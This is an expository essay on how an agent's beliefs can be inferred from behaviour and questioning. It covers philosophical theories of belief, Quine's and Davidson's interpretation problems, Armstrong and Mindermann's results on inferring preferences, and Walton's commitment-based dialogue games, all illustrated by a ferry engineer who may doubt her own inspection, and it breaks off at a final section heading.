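# Determining what an agent believes: the limits of behaviour and conversation, and the use of abductive inference

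## What a belief is, and why nobody else can observe it

Belief attribution is the practice of saying what someone, or something, takes to be true. People do it all day, mostly without noticing. A driver assumes that a pedestrian at the kerb has seen the car, a juror decides whether a witness thinks her own story is true, and a zoologist wonders whether an ape expects to find food behind a screen. People now ask what software believes, too. The observer usually has only words and actions as evidence, and must infer the belief from them. Philosophers have long argued about how much such evidence can establish, while decision theorists, psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists have had to find practical methods for using it.

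Suppose the owner of a passenger ferry pays an engineer to inspect it, and the engineer announces publicly that it is seaworthy. The owner then offers her a free crossing, and she declines. Does she believe that the ferry is seaworthy?

Her announcement counts in favour of the belief, and her refusal seems to count against it. But the fee gave her a reason to make the announcement whatever she thought, and people turn down boat trips for many reasons unrelated to the hull. Before weighing this evidence, we need to settle what it is evidence of. People ordinarily use "believes" for at least four things without distinguishing them, and the engineer could have some of them without the others.

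### Belief, credence, acceptance and commitment

Philosophers use the word "belief" more widely than most people do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), it refers to the attitude someone has, roughly, whenever she takes something to be the case. This need not involve doubt or reflection. An ordinary adult believes that she has a head, even when she is thinking about something else. The object of a belief is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses, so an English speaker who says "snow is white" and a German speaker who says "Schnee ist weiss" can share one belief. Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025), an encyclopedia entry on the cognitive science of the subject, adds that someone who believes a claim will typically tend to act as if it were true. An agent therefore believes a proposition when it takes the proposition to be true in a way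 that normally guides its reasoning and action. An agent is anything that acts on information in pursuit of goals, whether a person, an animal or a software system.

The word "normally" is important there. In *A dialogue model of belief*, the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton (2010) builds a fuller definition from remarks by the American pragmatist Charles Peirce. Walton defines a belief as a stable state of an agent, hard to change and held more or less strongly, which guides the agent's desires, actions and inquiries. The agent would ordinarily assent to the proposition if asked, unless it is unaware of having the belief or wishes to conceal it. These two exceptions cause the difficulty, since an engineer with nothing to hide is easy to ask but seldom needs to be asked.

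Credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open. Lotteries suggest that belief is not just credence above some threshold. A woman holding one ticket in a large, fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose, yet many people feel that she may still not believe she will lose, because she regards the matter as open. She believes outright that her son is at school, with a credence well below 0.9999. If this description of her is right, no threshold separates what she believes from what she doesn't. Similarly, the engineer might put the chance of a safe season at 0.98, which someone could report either as thinking the ferry is sound or as having doubts about it.

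Acceptance is treating a proposition as a premise for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. In an example Walton takes from the philosopher Goldstein, a man who plays the stock market believes deep down that only the stockbroker is likely to profit, but greed leads him to accept the broker's forecast that he will make a fortune, and he invests on that basis. One can also believe something without accepting it. In a case from the philosopher Michael Bratman, someone about to climb a ladder believes that it is stable, but the stakes are so high that she won't rely on that belief until she has checked. Our engineer may, like the investor, have accepted that the ferry is seaworthy without believing it, perhaps because it passed every test on the official list and her job is to report on those tests. In that case, she would not be fully sincere in calling the ferry seaworthy, but she would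 not quite be lying either.

Finally, a commitment is a proposition an agent can be held to because of what it has said or done. The notion comes from the logician Charles Hamblin, who pictured each speaker in a conversation as keeping a store of the statements she has made. He called this store "a kind of persona of beliefs", which need not match the speaker's real beliefs. Liars commit themselves to things they do not believe, and so do people who concede a point for the sake of argument. Conversely, someone sworn to confidentiality may believe something for years without ever stating it.

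The engineer said in public that the ferry was seaworthy, so anyone can hold her to that commitment. Walton argues that some important notions also require belief, above all lying, since to lie is to put forward as true what one believes to be false. If the ferry sank, an inquiry could establish from the record what the engineer had said, but it would still have to determine whether she had lied.

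### Three accounts of what there is to find

Even if the question is about what she believes, rather than her public position or her exact credence, philosophers disagree about what sort of fact would answer it.

Representationalists hold that to believe that the ferry is seaworthy is to have a mental representation with that content, stored in the mind and playing the right role there. The representation must be available for drawing inferences and for working out how to get what one wants. In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version, it is something like a sentence in an inner language of thought. People who like this picture say the sentence is in the "belief box", a metaphor for the role it plays. An engineer who merely hopes that the ferry is seaworthy has a representation with the same content, but it plays a different role in her mind.

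On this view, finding a belief means establishing that the content is present and that it functions as a belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, think that psychologists can establish such facts indirectly. Retrieving a stored content should, other things being equal, take less time than inferring a new one. So a person who has stored the fact that there are eight planets should be quicker to agree that there are eight than that there are fewer than 127. They also argue that people keep their beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict one another. An engineer whose beliefs were fragmented in this way might have "the ferry is seaworthy" in the fragment that supplies her professional statements and "the ferry is not seaworthy" in the one that governs whether she boards it. She would then believe both, so the question of what she believes would have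 a definite, if odd, answer.

Dispositionalists hold instead that to believe that there is beer in the fridge is to have the dispositions characteristic of someone who believes it, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer, feeling surprise on finding none, and concluding that there is beer in the house (Schwitzgebel, *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, 2022). Earlier dispositionalists tried to define belief by outward behaviour alone, but this raised two difficulties. What a person does about a belief that it will rain depends on whether she thinks umbrellas work and whether she minds getting wet, so no particular behaviour goes with the belief by itself. And a Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had every reason to hide it. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), Schwitzgebel meets both difficulties by counting feelings and inferences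 among the dispositions, so the Muscovite's silent disapproval helps make it true that he has the belief.

For a dispositionalist, finding out what someone believes means finding out how she is disposed to act and feel. To learn whether the engineer believes the ferry is safe, we can ask whether she would send her children across on it, whether she feels relief when it docks, and whether news of a leak would surprise her. If the answers conflict, a dispositionalist can say that hers is an in-between case, and that there is no hidden fact about what she really believes.

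Interpretationists are also interested in patterns of behaviour, but they tie belief to how an outside observer could interpret those patterns. The philosopher Daniel Dennett starts from methods of prediction. We can use physics to predict where a diver will hit the water, and knowledge of how hearts work to predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. But when Heddy boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on provisions, the pattern is obvious only to someone who supposes that she believes a hurricane may be coming and wants to be safe. Dennett holds that having a belief is nothing more than behaving in a way that such attributions capture well. He accepts that a good enough chess program would therefore have beliefs about its opponent's plans. Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, starts from a stranger whose language nobody knows. He counts any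 being as a believer if one could in principle come to interpret its utterances and actions as rational.

On this account, someone who has found the best overall interpretation of the engineer has found what she believes. Dennett and Davidson both allow that incompatible interpretations can sometimes tie for best, in which case there may be no fact about which is correct. For example, one interpreter might say that the engineer trusts the ferry and dislikes the sea, and another that she distrusts the ferry and likes the fee. Usually some further question or event would favour one of them. If nothing ever could, an interpretationist would have no reason to insist that one of them is right.

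The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case on which the accounts disagree. Rudolfo, an alien whose internal workings nobody knows, settles into American life as a tax lawyer, football fan and activist for the Democratic Party. An interpretationist will say Rudolfo believes that a field goal is worth three points, since this makes excellent sense of what he says and does during games. A dispositionalist of the older, behavioural kind will agree. A representationalist can't answer without knowing how Rudolfo works inside. If nothing in him stores or retrieves contents, then on the representationalist's account he has no beliefs about field goals, however well he explains them.

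Schwitzgebel has an alien example of his own, Alpha-1, and thinks it obvious that Alpha-1 believes there is beer in the fridge, whatever its inner architecture. But he describes Alpha-1 as feeling surprise and talking to itself in inner speech, whereas Rudolfo's story mentions only behaviour. If feelings belong in the profile, a dispositionalist like Schwitzgebel also needs to know something about Rudolfo that nobody can observe in his behaviour, though not the same thing the representationalist needs to know.

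A representationalist might object that anything able to practise tax law must have representations in it somewhere. Schwitzgebel replies that if "storing a representation" only means being so constituted as to act and react like a believer, the representationalist is a dispositionalist using misleading vocabulary. If it means something definite about architecture, it is a risky empirical claim. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), Schwitzgebel develops the objection by asking which of many nearly equivalent contents is supposed to have caused a given action. If someone got up to get a beer, was it because she had stored "there is beer in the fridge" or "there is Lucky Lager in the fridge"? Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept the empirical risk, and think experiments can answer questions about what a person has stored. In *Lack of Attitude*, Crane and Farkas (2026)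 reject both views. They compare beliefs with character traits, and treat attributions of either as idealised models of a person's unconscious dispositions, which help explain the person without corresponding to any robust, enduring state.

The dispute remains open. In ordinary humans, the pattern of dispositions and the stored representation, if there is one, presumably occur together, and Schwitzgebel concedes that the dispute may then be minor. It matters more to the engineer when an agent is built differently from us.

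### Why the belief stays out of view

A bystander on the quay cannot directly observe what the engineer believes under any of the three accounts, though for different reasons. If a belief is a stored representation, it is inside her. If it is a disposition, it concerns what she would do in circumstances most of which never arise. We can watch salt dissolve, but it was already soluble in the packet, when nobody could see that it was. If a belief is a pattern, as the interpretationist holds, it is public enough, but it includes everything the engineer does or would do, and the bystander has only seen her make one announcement and refuse one boat trip.

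The engineer does not ordinarily have to watch herself decline a crossing to learn what she thinks of the ferry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* says that for the most part I know what I think and feel directly, without inferring it from evidence, whereas I learn what you think and feel through your behaviour. The qualification "for the most part" is needed because people are sometimes wrong about themselves and others sometimes correct them, but these exceptions do not give anyone else direct knowledge of what the engineer thinks.

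The British philosopher A. J. Ayer argued in 1953 that better equipment could not let anyone observe another person's belief directly. He began by comparing other minds with the past. Nobody alive now saw the Battle of Hastings, but that is an accident of when they were born, and there is no contradiction in the idea of having been there. But it is no accident that one person is not another. Even telepathy, Ayer concluded, would in this respect be "no better than the telephone". Suppose that a telepath stands near the engineer and the thought "that hull will not last the winter" comes into his mind with a feeling of dread. The thought and the dread are now his. To learn anything about the engineer, he needs grounds for supposing that she is having them too and that his are a faithful copy, and those grounds will be the usual indirect evidence.

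The telepath would find it even harder to observe beliefs than the thoughts and feelings Ayer was concerned with, which come and go. The engineer's belief about the ferry, whatever it is, persists while she is asleep or doing her accounts, when she has no experience of it for the telepath to share. Even a passing thought that the hull is weak might be a worry she at once dismisses. To find out, he would have to keep watching what she does with the thought, like everyone else.

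Some philosophers resist this picture and have revived the idea that we know other minds by perceiving them, much as we perceive tables and trees. This is somewhat plausible for anger, which can show in a face, but it is harder to see how we could perceive an opinion about a hull, because such an opinion has no characteristic look. Others treat testimony as a basic source of such knowledge, so that I can know what you think because you tell me. That is surely right in a great many cases, but it doesn't help with the engineer, because the owner is paying her and we therefore doubt what she tells us.

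The difficulty extends beyond creatures with an inner life. Walton points out that programmers meet it when they build systems in which software agents made by different teams interact. The designer of such a system generally cannot inspect the agents' internal states. Even with access, the designer could not rely on a test of those states, because a sufficiently clever rival can always build an agent that passes. Many researchers in the field have therefore stopped trying to determine what the agents believe and instead track their public commitments, which can be checked.

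### Two problems of other minds

Ayer's remarks belong to a debate that includes the question of whether other people have minds at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a "thin" sceptical problem from a "thick" one. The thin problem is that people are sometimes deceived about what another person thinks or feels, and everyone has to cope with it. The thick problem is that everybody else might be an automaton that moves and talks as I do but has no thoughts or feelings. Few people outside philosophy worry about this. In the Open University's *Other Minds*, a filmed discussion with the philosopher Godfrey Vesey, Ayer says that in practice he does not doubt that Vesey thinks, feels and suffers pain, but he insists that there is a real theoretical problem about what right he has to assume it.

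What follows concerns the everyday question of what a particular agent thinks. We do not have to answer the sceptic about other minds first, and doing so would not get us far. Even if we grant that the engineer has a mind as rich as anyone's, we still have to find out what she believes about the ferry. The same form of argument can be used for both problems. Ayer held, while admitting that he was not entirely satisfied with the answer, that we may attribute mental states to other people because doing so explains their behaviour. This kind of reasoning, called abductive inference, can also be applied to particular beliefs.

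Keeping the questions apart takes more care with an animal or a machine, because accounts of belief disagree about which of them can have beliefs at all. Mandelbaum and Ballarini note that only philosophers who leaned heavily towards dispositionalism used to credit chess computers with beliefs, and that large language models, AI systems trained on text, may qualify on a wider range of theories. One can still ask what such a system takes to be true, in the sense of what guides its reasoning and action, without settling whether it feels anything.

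## Why the same behaviour fits many different beliefs

The owner paid the engineer for her announcement, but nobody paid her to turn down the crossing, so her refusal may seem better evidence of what she thinks of the ferry. If the early dispositionalists had succeeded in defining belief by outward behaviour alone, a patient observer could have worked out an agent's beliefs by watching what it did. In *Perceiving* (1957), the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm argued that such definitions fail, concentrating on the case he thought most favourable to them, expecting something to happen.

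Suppose we define expecting an event as being in a bodily state that the event would fulfil, or that its absence would disrupt with surprise or shock. Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. If he meets her but takes her for someone else, the state isn't fulfilled, so the definition has to add that he perceives her as his aunt. If he believes that the railway station is the bus terminal, meeting her there may surprise him, so the definition has to mention where he believes he is. And if he doesn't care much about his aunt, her absence may not disturb him, so it has to add that he is looking for her. Each addition uses a mental term, which the definition was meant to avoid. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite had suggested that a man believes something if he acts in a way that would tend to get him what he wants if it were true. Chisholm replied that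 people have gone over Niagara Falls wishing to survive and believing, correctly, that the water at the bottom is deep, although going over the falls doesn't tend to keep people alive.

Like the belief about rain, Jones's expectation affects what he does only in combination with his desires and other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a possible way to avoid the resulting circular definition, though philosophers did not discuss it widely until behavioural definitions had lost favour. The technique, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, defines all of an agent's mental states at once by their relations to one another, to what the agent perceives and to what it does. Even if this removes the circularity, it does little to help the bystander on the quay, because a great many sets of beliefs and desires would still fit the engineer's conduct.

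### The boarding threshold

Suppose the engineer values a safe crossing at 1 unit, drowning at −1,000 and staying ashore at 0. If *p* is her credence that the ferry will sink on this trip, the expected value of boarding is (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 1,000. That is positive only if *p* is below 1/1,001, or about 0.001. She will therefore decline at any credence above roughly one in a thousand, and also if she simply dislikes boats.

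| The engineer | Credence that it will sink | Value of a safe crossing | Expected value of boarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.8% sure that the ferry is sound | 0.002 | 1 | −1.002 |
| Sure that it will sink | 1 | 1 | −1,000 |
| Sure that it is sound, but hates the sea | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Three women stay on the quay rather than make a sea trip. One expects to drown, one has mild doubts about the trip's safety, and one hates the sea. Asking how strongly each woman objects would identify the one who expects to drown, but it wouldn't distinguish the other two, because each would pay about one unit to avoid the trip.

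We would have learned little more if she had boarded. With a dying brother on the far shore, a safe crossing might be worth 1,000 to her, and she would then board at any credence in sinking below one half. "It will sink today" is also a different proposition from "it is unseaworthy". An engineer who gives the ferry a 2% chance of sinking during a season of 400 crossings puts the risk of any one crossing at about 1 in 20,000, so with the original values she would board willingly despite real doubts about the hull.

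These sums also assume that she chooses the option with the highest expected value. If she follows some other rule, such as never travelling on a vessel she has inspected, her refusal may not depend on her credence.

### Solving for meaning and belief together

When she says "the ferry is seaworthy", her words are evidence of what she believes only for someone who knows what she means by them, and finding that out requires knowing what she believes. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed that the meaning of a word for a speaker is the condition a thing must fulfil for him to be willing to apply the word to it. Chisholm imagined Karl, a German speaker, who sees a fox, takes it for a dog and agrees that it is a "Hund". On Carnap's proposal, the fox then fulfils the condition for being a "Hund", even though the word means "dog". The obvious correction is that Karl must *believe* that the thing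 fulfils the condition, but then nobody can work out what he means without knowing what he believes.

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who did most to make this a central problem, imagined a translator among people whose language no outsider knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his example. A rabbit runs past and a native says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" when other rabbits appear, and once when an owl does. The native says yes to the rabbits and no to the owl. But a second translator, who suspects that these people recognise only parts of things, writes down "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part". The same answers fit this translation equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached parts of one. To decide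 between the translations, one might point to the ear, then to the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. Quine replies that the phrase translated as "is the same as" might instead mean "is part of the same rabbit as", in which case a "yes" is consistent with both translations. Many philosophers find this unconvincing, but others have defended Quine on the ground that one can always adjust the rest of the translation to match, however odd the result.

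Davidson, Quine's student, turned translation into radical interpretation, in which the interpreter must work out what a speaker means and believes with no prior knowledge of either. Davidson assumes the interpreter knows which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. Someone holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what she believes, so the interpreter must infer both from one kind of observation. To get started, he provisionally fixes her beliefs by assuming that she is rational and sees roughly what anyone would see. This is an application of the principle of charity, the assumption that others are largely rational and largely right. If she says "Es regnet" when rain is falling, the interpreter supposes she believes it is raining and concludes that this is what the sentence means. He then tests this hypothesis on other occasions and with other sentences,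 revising it as he goes.

The principle of charity can allow more than one interpretation. Suppose a woman regularly calls emeralds "blue". An interpreter can say that she means green by "blue" and has true beliefs about emeralds, or that she means blue and has a false belief about their colour. Davidson thought either interpretation was acceptable as long as the interpreter kept to it.

The engineer's announcement allows a similar choice. If surveyors call a vessel "seaworthy" once it has passed every test on the official list, she may have stated a true belief that the ferry had passed them. If she meant that the ferry was fit to go to sea, she made a stronger claim, which may be false. David Lewis thought that Davidson had relied too much on language, and wanted interpreters to work out a speaker's beliefs and desires before the meanings of her words. He required, among other things, that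 these beliefs and desires give her good reasons for what she does, and that she be willing to assert only what she takes to be very probably true. The owner's fee is a reason to doubt that the engineer meets the second condition.

### Charity towards people who make mistakes

Philosophers differ on how generous an interpreter should be. Quine's translator prefers the translation that makes the largest number of the native's sentences true, while Davidson's interpreter aims to make the speaker intelligible, which can mean attributing an error to her. Richard Grandy made this allowance for error central to his principle of humanity, from *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). Under this principle, an interpreter should attribute to the speaker the beliefs and desires that the interpreter supposes he would have in her circumstances.

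Suppose a deckhand has read a forged inspection certificate and says the rotten hull is sound. An interpreter who followed Grandy would say that the deckhand has a false belief, because anyone who had read that certificate would have it too. An interpreter who wanted above all to make the deckhand's statements true would have to look for an unusual meaning of "sound". Grandy's interpretation is surely better. Davidson's version of charity can also lead to it, so his principle and Grandy's often agree in practice.

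A forged certificate can mislead a rational person, but people also reason badly from good information, and in those cases Grandy's principle has a clearer advantage. Dennett argued that we attribute beliefs by assuming that the agent is rational, and that no coherent description in terms of beliefs fits someone who falls short of this. Stephen Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, replied with the example of a boy who gives him the wrong change at a lemonade stand. Stich concludes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is trying to steal two cents. In another of his examples, an astronaut miscalculates a setting and sends his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. Both descriptions are coherent, even though they describe people who reason badly.

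Experiments provide harder cases. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985), Stich describes a task devised by the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird. They showed people four cards, each with one half masked, and asked which masks they would have to remove to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. The correct answer is to unmask the card showing a circle on the left and the card showing a blank on the right, because no other card could break the rule. Five of the 128 university students tested answered correctly.

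Some of the other 123 had asked for only the first card, but then uncovered both and found a circle opposite the blank on the second. They agreed that the second card made the rule false, yet still insisted that they had needed to see only the first. So they had understood the rule, and the charitable explanation, that they had interpreted it differently, doesn't fit them. They are best described as believing something that plainly did not follow from what they knew.

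Stich concludes that when we attribute beliefs, we assume the other person is similar to us in relevant ways, which need not include being rational. We readily attribute errors we can imagine making, but look for a hidden motive or a misunderstanding when we can't imagine making the error. He illustrates the difference with two factory employees. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop an operation that leads to an explosion. His data implied danger, but the theorem needed to show this was not proved until six months later, so nobody expects him to have drawn the conclusion. Otto has memorised the instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashes. He sees it flash, but says afterwards that it never occurred to him to give the order. A board of inquiry would not accept this explanation without investigating further.

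### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

If an interpreter may attribute errors as well as beliefs and desires, there are even more ways to explain an action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how serious this problem is for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer observes what a person does and tries to infer what she wants. They describe the person by a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The policy specifies what she would do in every situation, and the planner includes all her rationality and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

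Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. One such planner outputs that policy whatever reward function it is given, which proves the theorem. More observation cannot help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

Preferring simple explanations overcomes most results of this kind, but it does not rule out absurd explanations of a person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and found that three absurd ones are among the simplest available. In the first, the person wants nothing and happens to behave as she does. In the second, she wants at each moment to do exactly what she is doing. In the third, she least wants to do whatever she is doing, and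 always chooses what she wants least. Each needs only a few lines of code added to a description of her behaviour. A realistic account has to include much more, such as how much an irrelevant number changes the price she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on the price she will pay for wine.

The claim that realistic accounts are more complex is a conjecture supported by examples, and all the results assume a reasonable programming language. A further result does not need the conjecture. If we reverse both parts of the correct pair, the person wants the opposite of what she really wants, and she is as bad at pursuing it as she really is good at pursuing her goals. Her behaviour is identical and the program is hardly any longer, so simplicity gives no useful reason to prefer the correct pair to the reversed one.

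Armstrong and Mindermann were trying to infer goals, and their model does not represent beliefs separately from the rest of the planner. Their first theorem is easy to extend to beliefs, since for any behaviour and any belief there is some decision procedure that connects them, even if that procedure ignores the belief. The reversal does not apply to beliefs as it stands, because someone with reversed goals and a reversed procedure could have the same beliefs as before.

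However, the same behaviour can still fit if an agent's goals and beliefs are reversed together. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who calls Bob's bet in poker when she could have folded. She may want the money and think she will probably win, based on the cards. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and think she will probably lose because he seems confident.

We can treat the ferry the same way. If we swap "sinks" and "arrives" in the description of the engineer who gives sinking a credence of 0.002, we get a woman who is 99.8% sure that the ferry will sink, would mildly enjoy drowning (worth 1) and dreads arriving (−1,000). For her, boarding has an expected value of 0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 1,000, which is again −1.002, so she declines as the engineer does. If both women then see water in the bilge, the engineer thinks sinking more likely and becomes more reluctant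 to board. The second woman becomes equally reluctant only if she takes the water as a sign that the ferry will arrive. We rule her out because we assume that people do not respond to evidence backwards.

### What narrows the field

Ordinary observers do much better than these results might suggest, partly because they see more than one action. Suppose that the engineer could send her car across on the ferry, and that having it there is worth 1 to her and losing it is worth −100. She will send it if she puts the chance of sinking below 1/101, or about 0.01. The mild doubter and the sea-hater both send the car and stay behind, but the woman who is sure that the ferry will sink keeps her car at home. If the engineer then crosses the same water every Friday on a different ferry, we can also rule out the sea-hater. These two further observations separate the three women in the table, and bets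 with carefully chosen stakes can separate credences more finely.

This works because we have assumed that she values her car much as other people do, wants the same things on Friday as on Monday, and generally does what she expects to turn out best. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative, and hold that nobody can derive them from observed behaviour alone. But people regularly judge what others want and where others are being irrational, they point out, and often agree. So people must already share such assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of them would let a machine infer the rest from data.

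Evolution may not justify the assumptions. Stich finds in Dennett the argument that natural selection favours true beliefs and therefore rational ways of forming them, but he objects that it favours whatever helps an animal to survive. The psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. After a single episode the rats avoided the flavour, and other laboratories found the same even when the radiation came as much as twelve hours after the meal. The rats behaved as if they believed that the food had poisoned them, which was false. If most illnesses in the wild also have causes other than food, rats are usually wrong about this. But the behaviour can still help rats to survive, because eating a poisonous food may kill them and avoiding a harmless one does them little harm.

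Our shared evolutionary history is therefore a reason to expect other people to make the kinds of mistakes we make, as Grandy's principle requires, but it is only weak support for expecting them to be right. Even among humans, the expectation of similar mistakes has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. The expectation needs separate support for agents that share neither our history nor our bodies, such as language models.

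### When there may be nothing to find

Evidence underdetermines several incompatible hypotheses when it fits all of them. This limits what an observer can tell, but one of the hypotheses may still be true. One is plainly true of each of the three women on the quay. They would behave differently if offered another ferry, even if nobody ever offers one, so a dispositionalist will say that they have different beliefs. A representationalist who finds different contents stored in them will agree.

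Quine made the stronger claim that no fact makes either translator of "gavagai" right. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that evidence underdetermines every science, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine answered that translation has a further problem. Once we accept a theory of physics, we take it to fix all the facts, but two translators who agree about every physical fact, including everything the native is disposed to say, can still translate him differently. Quine inferred that there is no further fact for them to be right or wrong about.

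His conclusion is hard to accept in full because it applies to every speaker. There would be no fact, even for the engineer, about what the engineer meant by "seaworthy", and several critics have taken this as a reason to reject the argument. Davidson drew a milder conclusion. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. That seems right for the woman who calls emeralds "blue", at least if she would go on using the word the same way whatever anyone showed her. The comparison seems odd for the engineer, who either expects to drown or doesn't. Lewis thought that if two interpretations met all his conditions and still gave someone radically different beliefs and desires, we should look for a condition he had missed.

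Some of the missing information may be inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice's poker decisions come from a short program. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, she is playing for money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is *below* one half, she is trying to lose to him. Her call is the same in both cases. Reading the program would show which goal she has, provided the reader knows what its variables stand for. A programmer's names for them might be misleading, and in a human brain they have no names.

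## Questioning an agent and testing its answers

We can't read the engineer's brain as we might read Alice's poker program, but we can ask her about the ferry. Suppose the harbour authority sends an investigator to question her. The owner's fee has already made her answers doubtful, but a long series of questions is more promising than a single one because he can compare each answer with her earlier ones, with the inspection records and with what she has done.

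### A public record instead of private beliefs

To make these comparisons, he needs a record of what she has committed herself to, and he can use Hamblin's commitment store for this. She can remove a statement from the store by retracting it. If she is obliged to be consistent, she may add only statements that do not contradict those already in it. Hamblin based his theory of argument on what people accept because he thought the word "believed" conjured up pictures of mental states.

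The designers of multi-agent software who track public commitments first tried to use beliefs. In the 1990s they wanted a common language for their programs and had to define what its messages meant. One proposal copied the norms of sincere conversation. *A dialogue model of belief* discusses a rule of this kind, under which a program may tell another program something only if it believes it and can establish that the other does not. The rule would stop even an honest program from closing a negotiation by repeating the agreed price, because its partner would already believe that this was the price. More seriously, nobody knew how to check whether a program was obeying the rule.

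The problem of semantic verification is how to check that an agent conforms to the semantics of its communication language. *Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages* (Wooldridge, 2000) counts the semantics as verifiable if an independent observer could determine whether the agent conforms to them. Conformity to the grammar is easy to check. But if a program may send an "inform" message only when it believes the content, the observer has to find out what the program believes. *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) pointed out that we do not know how to attribute beliefs of this kind to programs.

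Wooldridge proposed using a technical notion of knowledge instead. A program knows that the hold is flooded if the hold is flooded in every state of the whole system in which the program is at the same point in its code with the same contents in its memory. Someone who has the code can in principle work this out. The actual state is always one of these states, so a program can know only truths. If a faulty sensor leads it to treat a dry hold as flooded, it does not know that the hold is flooded, and the definition provides no other way to describe its mistake. The proposal solves the verification problem but leaves out false belief, which is often what an observer most wants to find.

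*A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (Singh) rejects any semantics based on the private beliefs and intentions of independently built agents. The alternative is to define messages by public commitments. A program that wins an auction with a bid of $5 then owes $5, just as a human bidder would whether or not she meant to pay, and anyone with the message log can check whether it paid. *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification* (Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero, 2026) recommends a related check for agents built on language models, which keep no explicit list of beliefs or commitments. The check translates the transcript into logic and looks for contradictions. Such checks may be enough for trade, but they are not enough for the investigator, because the engineer could honour every commitment she has made and still think that the ferry will sink.

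### Bringing unstated commitments to light

Walton's dialogue system CB, which he published in 1984, turns the commitment store into a game with strict rules. Two participants take turns, and each can make four kinds of move:

- A statement, S, goes into the speaker's store.
- A withdrawal, "no commitment S", takes S out again.
- A question, "S?", allows three replies: S, not S, or "no commitment S".
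- A challenge, "Why S?", allows two replies: "no commitment S", or some other statement from which S follows.

Challenging a statement S also adds S to the hearer's commitments unless she disowns it at once. If the questioner shows that something follows immediately from her commitments, it becomes one of them, and she cannot withdraw it on its own. The winner is the first participant to show that his thesis follows from the other's commitments.

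CB covers only what the participants have put on record. But the engineer may be committed to something she has never said, because it follows from her other statements, because one of her arguments needs it as a premise, or because she has sworn to keep it confidential. The extended system CBV (V for "veiled") therefore gives each store a hidden part that neither participant can see. Under its one new rule, if someone says "no commitment S" when S is in the hidden part of her store, S moves immediately to the visible part.

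Let S be "the ferry is seaworthy", T "the ferry passed every test on the official list" and C "the plating below the waterline is corroded". Suppose the official tests do not cover this corrosion, and the engineer noticed it but has never mentioned it. C therefore starts in the hidden part of her store.

| Move | Visible part of her store | Hidden part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The investigator asks whether S | empty | C |
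| 2. The engineer states S | S | C |
| 3. He asks why S | S | C |
| 4. She offers T, and "if T then S" | S; T; if T then S | C |
| 5. He asks whether C | S; T; if T then S | C |
| 6. She replies "no commitment C" | S; T; if T then S; C | empty |
| 7. He asks whether S is false if C is true | S; T; if T then S; C | empty |
| 8. She states "if C then not S" | S; T; if T then S; C; if C then not S | empty |

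The investigator can now show that "not S" follows from C and her last statement, so she is committed to both S and its denial. Withdrawing S would not resolve the contradiction, since he can show that S also follows from T and "if T then S". She would most naturally give up the claim that a ferry that passes the official tests is seaworthy. That would begin to suggest that she accepted that the ferry was seaworthy for the purposes of her report but did not believe it.

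Move 6 is the least realistic part of the game. The rules put C in the visible store, whereas a real investigator has to get the engineer to admit to the corrosion by asking about it in light of what she has already said. The new rule also applies only when she replies "no commitment". If she had denied the corrosion, "not C" would have gone into the visible part of her store and C would have stayed hidden. So CBV is a better model of how questioning exposes someone evasive or forgetful than of how it exposes a liar. Even when the engineer is evasive, her store contains only commitments, and Walton still has to infer abductively what she believes from the commitments she maintains under questioning.

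### Checking the answers against one another and against the facts

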